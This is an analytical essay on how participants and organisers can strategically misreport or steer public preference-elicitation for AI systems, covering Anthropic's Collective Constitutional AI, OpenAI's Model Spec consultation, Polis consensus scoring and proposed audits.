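People's past behaviour can mislead an AI system about their priorities even when they aren't trying to deceive it. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) mention low-income rural households that depend on cars and spend up to 30% of their income on transport. A system trained on these households' trips might infer that they like driving and recommend roads when they would rather have a bus.

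Making false signals harder to send does not help here. These households already do the best they can with the options they have, and the collegial condition only gives them more reason to continue. Cycling 20 kilometres to show that they want an alternative would take great effort, while people with more options can show this more easily.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, review methods that infer the constraints behind people's behaviour. But if no bus exists, people's car trips could reflect either a love of driving or a lack of choice. To find out which, an organiser would have to run a trial bus service or ask people what they would do with other options, which again invites misreports. Inexperience causes a similar problem, because people who are still learning a task do not yet act in their own best interests.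 Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) address this in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

### People who know that a machine is learning from them

Recommender systems show how people act when misleading behaviour takes little effort. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), people changed how they used a music recommender depending on what the researchers told them about its algorithm. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 users of recommender platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to change other people's feeds.

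People can send such signals while barely changing what they do. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) tested a strategy in which a group promotes a song by inserting it at chosen places in its members' playlists. The members can keep listening to almost the same music.

Misleading behaviour can sometimes increase welfare. Fedorova and colleagues show that a recommender may overlook a minority's tastes if it learns too little about them. If enough mainstream users pretend to like a niche item, the system can start recommending it to the people who actually want it, without making anyone else's recommendations worse. A rule that enforced honesty would remove this remedy, so the designer would have to find another way to learn what the minority likes.

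Recent theory has mostly kept the cooperative setting or assumed that people do not try to mislead the learner. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated assistance games, but only for one person who shares the machine's reward. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) shows how to infer several people's utilities from whether they follow recommendations. It assumes that people respond strategically to each other, but that they treat each recommendation separately and do not try to influence what the system learns.

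Araldo and colleagues come closer to the original problem. In their model, a regulator offers travellers a personal incentive to choose a greener option and infers each traveller's type from past trips. A keen cyclist could drive more often to look like someone who needs a larger incentive, but would then make many trips they did not want. In round $t$, the gain from this pretence is at most

$$R\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)D},$$

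where $R$ is the difference in the traveller's expected utility between the largest and smallest incentives, and $D$ measures how clearly one trip can distinguish the two types. If the pretence costs at least a fifth of $R$ per round and $D$ is 0.01, it cannot pay in the first eight rounds. After that the guarantee lapses, because the regulator has seen enough trips for the pretence to be convincing. In Fickinger and colleagues' model, by contrast, more rounds of work strengthen honesty, because the machine acts only once, at the end.

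Araldo and colleagues also ran simulations based on travel choices in London, with incentives of up to £0.90 for cycling. Travellers who pretended to be a different type lost more than they gained, but they would have benefited if the regulator had believed the type they declared. Araldo and colleagues assume that a traveller who pretends does so consistently, because people have limited capacity to plan. An organisation with analysts could choose which trips to fake, and stop once the regulator had classified it as it wanted.

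## Public input to AI companies and the power of the organiser

Some AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did it in 2025. Each consulted about 1,000 people and kept the final decision for itself. Participants can try to steer the result by misreporting their priorities, but the company has more power over it because it chooses the participants, the questions and the aggregation rule.

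### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude using a list of principles, a method called constitutional AI. It wrote the original list itself, but in 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to produce an alternative list with the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample resembled the population in age, gender, income and region but excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the request to participants was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

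Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about the chatbot's behaviour. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the organisers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they judged irrelevant.

The aggregation rule favours statements that people with different opinions all support. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and each statement $s$ then received a score called group-aware consensus,

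$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} \Pr(\text{agree} \mid g, s),$$

which multiplies the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agree with it. Support of 90% in one group and 70% in the other gives 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 for 80% in both. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed 85% support in each. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training.

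Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. However, Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution was a research model, and Anthropic could decide whether to use any of the public's principles in Claude.

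### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and prepared four answers to each. Participants, who had to be able to read English, ranked the answers and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec.

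To find out where the public disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to it. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each drafted changes to the Spec based on these disagreements, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

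According to the news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (LLMBase, 2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support among participants, and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI explains that participants judged individual prompts without weighing wider effects such as mass political persuasion. This is a fair reason not to copy their answers into the rules, but OpenAI could have put the objection to the participants and asked them again. It also did not check the final proposals with them.

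OpenAI's own staff still decide what goes into its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that people from several departments approve the final version.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used more of the answers from the 2025 exercise. For each prompt, participants had rated six prepared criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The researchers turned these ratings into scores for comparing models. In a new test with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores do not set any of OpenAI's rules, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score is not always better.

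### Voting down rivals and repeating an idea

Neither company describes an organised attempt to skew its exercise. However, organisers would have benefited from one under the rules, and the published figures suggest roughly how many people they would have needed.

Anthropic's constitution had room for a fixed number of ideas. A participant whose favourite statement fell just short could therefore gain by voting against statements just above the cut-off, even ones they agreed with. On average, each of the 275 statements received at most 139 votes. Suppose 31 of 35 voters in a smaller opinion group agree with a statement, as do 92 of 104 in a larger one. Its score is 0.78, comfortably above the cut-off. If three people in the smaller group switch to "disagree", the score falls to 0.71, below the cut-off. Eight people in the larger group would have to switch to push the statement out.

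Fixing the cut-off in advance, for example by accepting every statement that scored above 0.72, would remove the incentive to vote down one statement to make room for another. If the opinion groups were also fixed, each statement would be decided by a separate vote. Participants would then do best by voting honestly, provided their view of one principle did not depend on which others were accepted.

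People can also try to submit many statements that express the same idea. If training uses 80 principles equally often and five of them express the same idea, that idea counts five times as much as an idea expressed once. Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. Extra statements also leave fewer votes for each one. With twice as many statements and the same number of votes, half as many allies could vote down a rival statement.

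Requiring 30 votes before anyone could add a statement slowed flooding. The researchers also merged near-duplicates by hand, with three people working independently and then settling their differences by consensus. A careful campaign would avoid obvious copies. It might propose that the chatbot should cite its sources, admit uncertainty and correct its own mistakes. These are separate ideas, but they all favour cautious factual answers. Moderators could hardly reject them without also excluding people who proposed them sincerely.

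OpenAI's participants could not add prompts, so they had less opportunity to flood the exercise. But the follow-up study's scoring formula gives a lot of weight to criteria that people write in. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

$$\text{average rating} \times (\text{number of raters})^{1/4}$$

to its score, before rescaling. If 16 people give a prepared criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A written-in criterion is rated only by its author, who can make it contribute just as much by giving it a 10. Three versions of the same idea would contribute 30. A shorter version of the dataset merges repeated criteria and keeps up to four of the most highly rated ones per prompt. This deals with the copies, but a single enthusiastic author may still beat 16 people who gave a criterion an average of 8. The remedy is simple: ask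 other participants to rate written-in criteria too. It would be needed before anyone trained a model on these scores.

### Enrolling allies and creating a veto

Both companies chose their participants instead of letting anyone join. To supply 5% of a random sample, a campaign's supporters have to make up about 5% of the pool from which the sample is drawn. In an open consultation, the campaign can just send its supporters a link. Pranksters quickly corrupted the chatbot Tay through an open channel. A recruited sample is harder to enter, but members of a survey panel can misstate their age or income to fit a quota, and a campaign can try to persuade people who are already on the panel.

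Requiring support from every opinion group is a strong defence against a minority that wants to impose its own principle, because its members cannot supply the votes needed from the other groups. But it also makes it easier to block other people's principles. Polis forms its groups from participants' votes, so a bloc that votes together on many statements might be classified as a separate group, whose support would then be required.

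Suppose that 95% of everyone else supports a principle, but only 20% of a bloc of 60 people out of 1,000 does:

| Where Polis puts the bloc | Support in each group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the two existing groups | 90.5%, 90.5% | 0.82 |
| In a third group of its own | 95%, 95%, 20% | 0.18 |

The bloc can vote honestly on the principle it opposes and need only coordinate its votes on other statements to look like a distinct group. A minimum group size would help against small blocs, but would also remove the protection from small minorities with a real grievance. The organiser could instead define the groups in advance, for instance by region or age, but this would shift some control over the groups from participants to the organiser.

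### How an organiser can steer the result

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, examines manipulation by organisers as well as participants. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts society's combined values in the direction the actor prefers. Misreporting is one example. An organiser can do the same through three choices that every exercise requires:

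| Choice | How an organiser could abuse it | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing: who counts | Include only allies | American adults who had heard of generative AI | English readers in 19 countries |
| Measurement: how to find out their values | Ask loaded questions or leave out options | Votes on statements, starting with 21 from the organisers | Rankings of four prepared answers to selected prompts |
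| Aggregation: how to combine them | Divide people into groups that favour one side | Support across opinion groups, up to 95 ideas | Drafts by a researcher and an automated system, then internal review |

Baum does not accuse either company of abusing these choices, and Huang and colleagues openly list theirs as subjective decisions. But every organiser has to make such choices, and several options are usually defensible. An organiser can work out which defensible option leads to the result it wants, choose it, and justify it with good arguments.

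Even a technical decision can settle a question of values. Anthropic's moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. An AI agent with an email account could, so a company that removed the statement when consulting the public about an agent would be deciding a controversial question without a vote.

The best evidence that organisers manipulate collective choices comes from elections. Baum mentions gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, and American parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia, which match their own interests. Authoritarian governments hold elections they have already arranged to win, and Baum warns that a company could likewise use a biased consultation to make its own preferences look legitimate. These examples show that people with a stake in the result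 often exploit their control over the rules, but they don't show that AI companies do so.

Participants and outsiders can also change whose values are counted, and what people value, after the organiser has fixed the rules. They can discourage opponents from taking part or spread disinformation. In Baum's most extreme scenario, one country builds a very powerful AI system to follow the values of everyone alive, and a second country kills the first country's population so that the system will follow the second country's values.

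### Why a strategyproof rule does not constrain the organiser

A strategyproof rule's guarantee assumes that the list of stakeholders, the questions and the rule itself are fixed, but the organiser can change all three.

In the running example, honest reports under Independent Markets give (40, 30, 30) for helpfulness, safety and privacy. Suppose that the developer also organises the exercise. It wants (60, 20, 20), and it has at least three ways to get closer:

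- It can change standing by admitting a second company that sincerely wants the same division.
- It can change measurement by listing helpfulness as two goals, "accurate answers" and "complete answers". The stakeholders then split their helpfulness points equally between the two.
- It can change aggregation by giving its own report an influence weight of 2.

Each of these changes produces the same allocation of 46.7 points to helpfulness, 23.3 to safety and 30 to privacy. The developer's total distance from its ideal point falls from 40 to 26.7, while the regulator's rises from 60 to 73.3. Everyone reported their priorities truthfully, and nobody could have gained by lying.

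Strategyproofness can make it easier for the organiser to steer the outcome. When people report honestly, an organiser with access to the reports can calculate exactly what each change to the rules would achieve. If it then picks a rule to suit itself, honest reporting may no longer be guaranteed, because participants have a reason to choose reports that influence which rule it picks.

### Choices before and after the consultation

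Most of a model's development lies outside a consultation on its principles. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, trace where collective decisions arise in machine learning:

1. Should anyone build the system for this purpose at all?
2. What data should developers collect, and which of it should they use?
3. Who labels the data, and what happens when labelers disagree?
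4. Which model architecture should developers choose, given its effects on cost, energy use and how well people can understand the system?
5. What should training reward, and how should developers measure success?
6. How should people be able to adjust the system once it is running?

In its experiment, Anthropic trained both models on the same set of harmful prompts to make the comparison fair. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts suited to the public's principles might have been better. If hardly any prompts concern disability, for example, a principle about accessibility has few chances to affect the model. An organiser could therefore accept every principle the public proposes and still, through its choice of prompts, leave some with almost no effect.

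Bachmann and colleagues add that different stakeholders may deserve different influence weights at different stages. Patients, for example, might have more say over the purpose of a medical system than over its architecture. The researchers suggest setting these weights democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advice, so that companies cannot use technical arguments to override the public. Someone would still have to appoint the council, but a council that the company does not appoint would be better than letting the company set weights that benefit itself.

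Baum reaches the same regress from the other direction. Society's combined values cannot determine who counts as society, because that decision has to come first. He therefore calls for a separate ethical standard for judging attempts to influence the process, and offers three possible tests. An action could be judged by whether an existing democratic process, such as the law, supports or forbids it; by whether it improves or worsens the choice of participants, measurement or aggregation; or by an independent ethical theory. Campaigning for women's right to vote passes the second test, since it improved the choice of who counts.

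Baum also considers limiting what the public decides. A system might mainly maximise people's wellbeing and follow their combined values only where this would reduce wellbeing very little. OpenAI already does something similar, since it is less likely to adopt public suggestions about rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. Limiting the public's role this way reduces the damage from a manipulated consultation, but it gives more power to whoever writes the fixed part. Baum accepts that designers can manipulate any ethical framework.

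### Possible checks on the organiser

The organiser could fix the rules before any reports arrive. To be useful, this commitment has to go beyond the formula, and should cover how participants are recruited, how questions are worded, the grounds for removing statements, the cut-off, and when the company may reject the result. Anthropic set its moderation criteria in advance, though applying them still took judgment. But an organiser that can predict the answers can still choose a favourable rule beforehand. Anthropic had run pilots, and OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people in February 2025, months before it published the main exercise. Letting somebody else choose between several acceptable rules, or drawing one by lot, would make such predictions less useful.

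Publishing the data lets outsiders check whether the organiser's choices changed the result. Anthropic released anonymised votes and the code it used to build the constitution, so anyone can try a different cut-off or count the opinion groups differently. Hitzig and colleagues suggest testing their scores in a similar way, by removing a criterion that some people find inappropriate and checking whether the same models still score higher. If a result stays the same under most reasonable choices, it matters less whether people trust the organiser.

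Nobody can tell from published data how participants would have answered prompts they never saw, or how excluded people would have answered at all. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the answers by demographic group, which protects participants' privacy but makes it harder to see whether the process served some of them badly. Publishing detailed individual records could also help a campaign check that its recruits voted as instructed.

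Outside auditors bound by confidentiality could see more, including rejected statements, recruitment records and the reasons for internal decisions. Bachmann and colleagues propose that formal criteria from social choice theory could serve as audit metrics. An auditor might add support for a principle to the recorded votes and check that this never makes the principle less likely to be selected, or swap two participants' complete ballots and check that the result stays the same. Such tests are easy to run on Anthropic's formula but much harder to run on OpenAI's internal review, where people weigh the public's preferences against safety policy and product plans, much as the transplant committees weighed reported priorities against other evidence.

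An audit of the votes also cannot show whether the trained model follows the public's input. Anthropic could not directly measure how well its models followed their principles. OpenAI's 80% agreement depends on how a reasoning model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI warns that a different model might interpret it differently. Auditors would need to test the trained model's behaviour on prompts that the company did not choose. This seems the most valuable of the three checks, because it is the only one that could catch a company that collected public input fairly and then ignored it.

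### Regulators as stakeholders and overseers

Neither company's exercise had regulators report their priorities separately. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that regulators, along with civil society groups, could represent members of the public in decisions that require technical expertise. A regulator would then be a stakeholder and, like any other, might exaggerate its priorities. For example, its staff may care more than the public does about avoiding a scandal, and ask for more safety than the public would want.

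A regulator could also oversee the process by requiring companies to publish their rules in advance, open their records to auditors or explain why they rejected a popular proposal. It is better placed to do this than the other participants because it can impose penalties. But overseeing the process conflicts with submitting a report to it. In the example above, the regulator prefers a rule that counts its own report twice, because this would change the result to (35, 35, 30) and reduce its distance from its ideal point from 60 to 50. If it also had to approve the rule, it could withhold approval until it got the extra weight. A company might also offer the regulator that weight in return for more lenient supervision.

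Separating the roles is easier than balancing them. One agency could report priorities while another, which submits no report, checks the process. Or the law could set minimum safety requirements outside the aggregation and leave stakeholders to divide the remaining points. The regulator would then have to defend its demands publicly before a legislature or a court, instead of submitting them as one report among several. This still depends on the government being accountable. Baum points out that where a country's democracy is heavily biased, state involvement could introduce the same bias into its AI systems.
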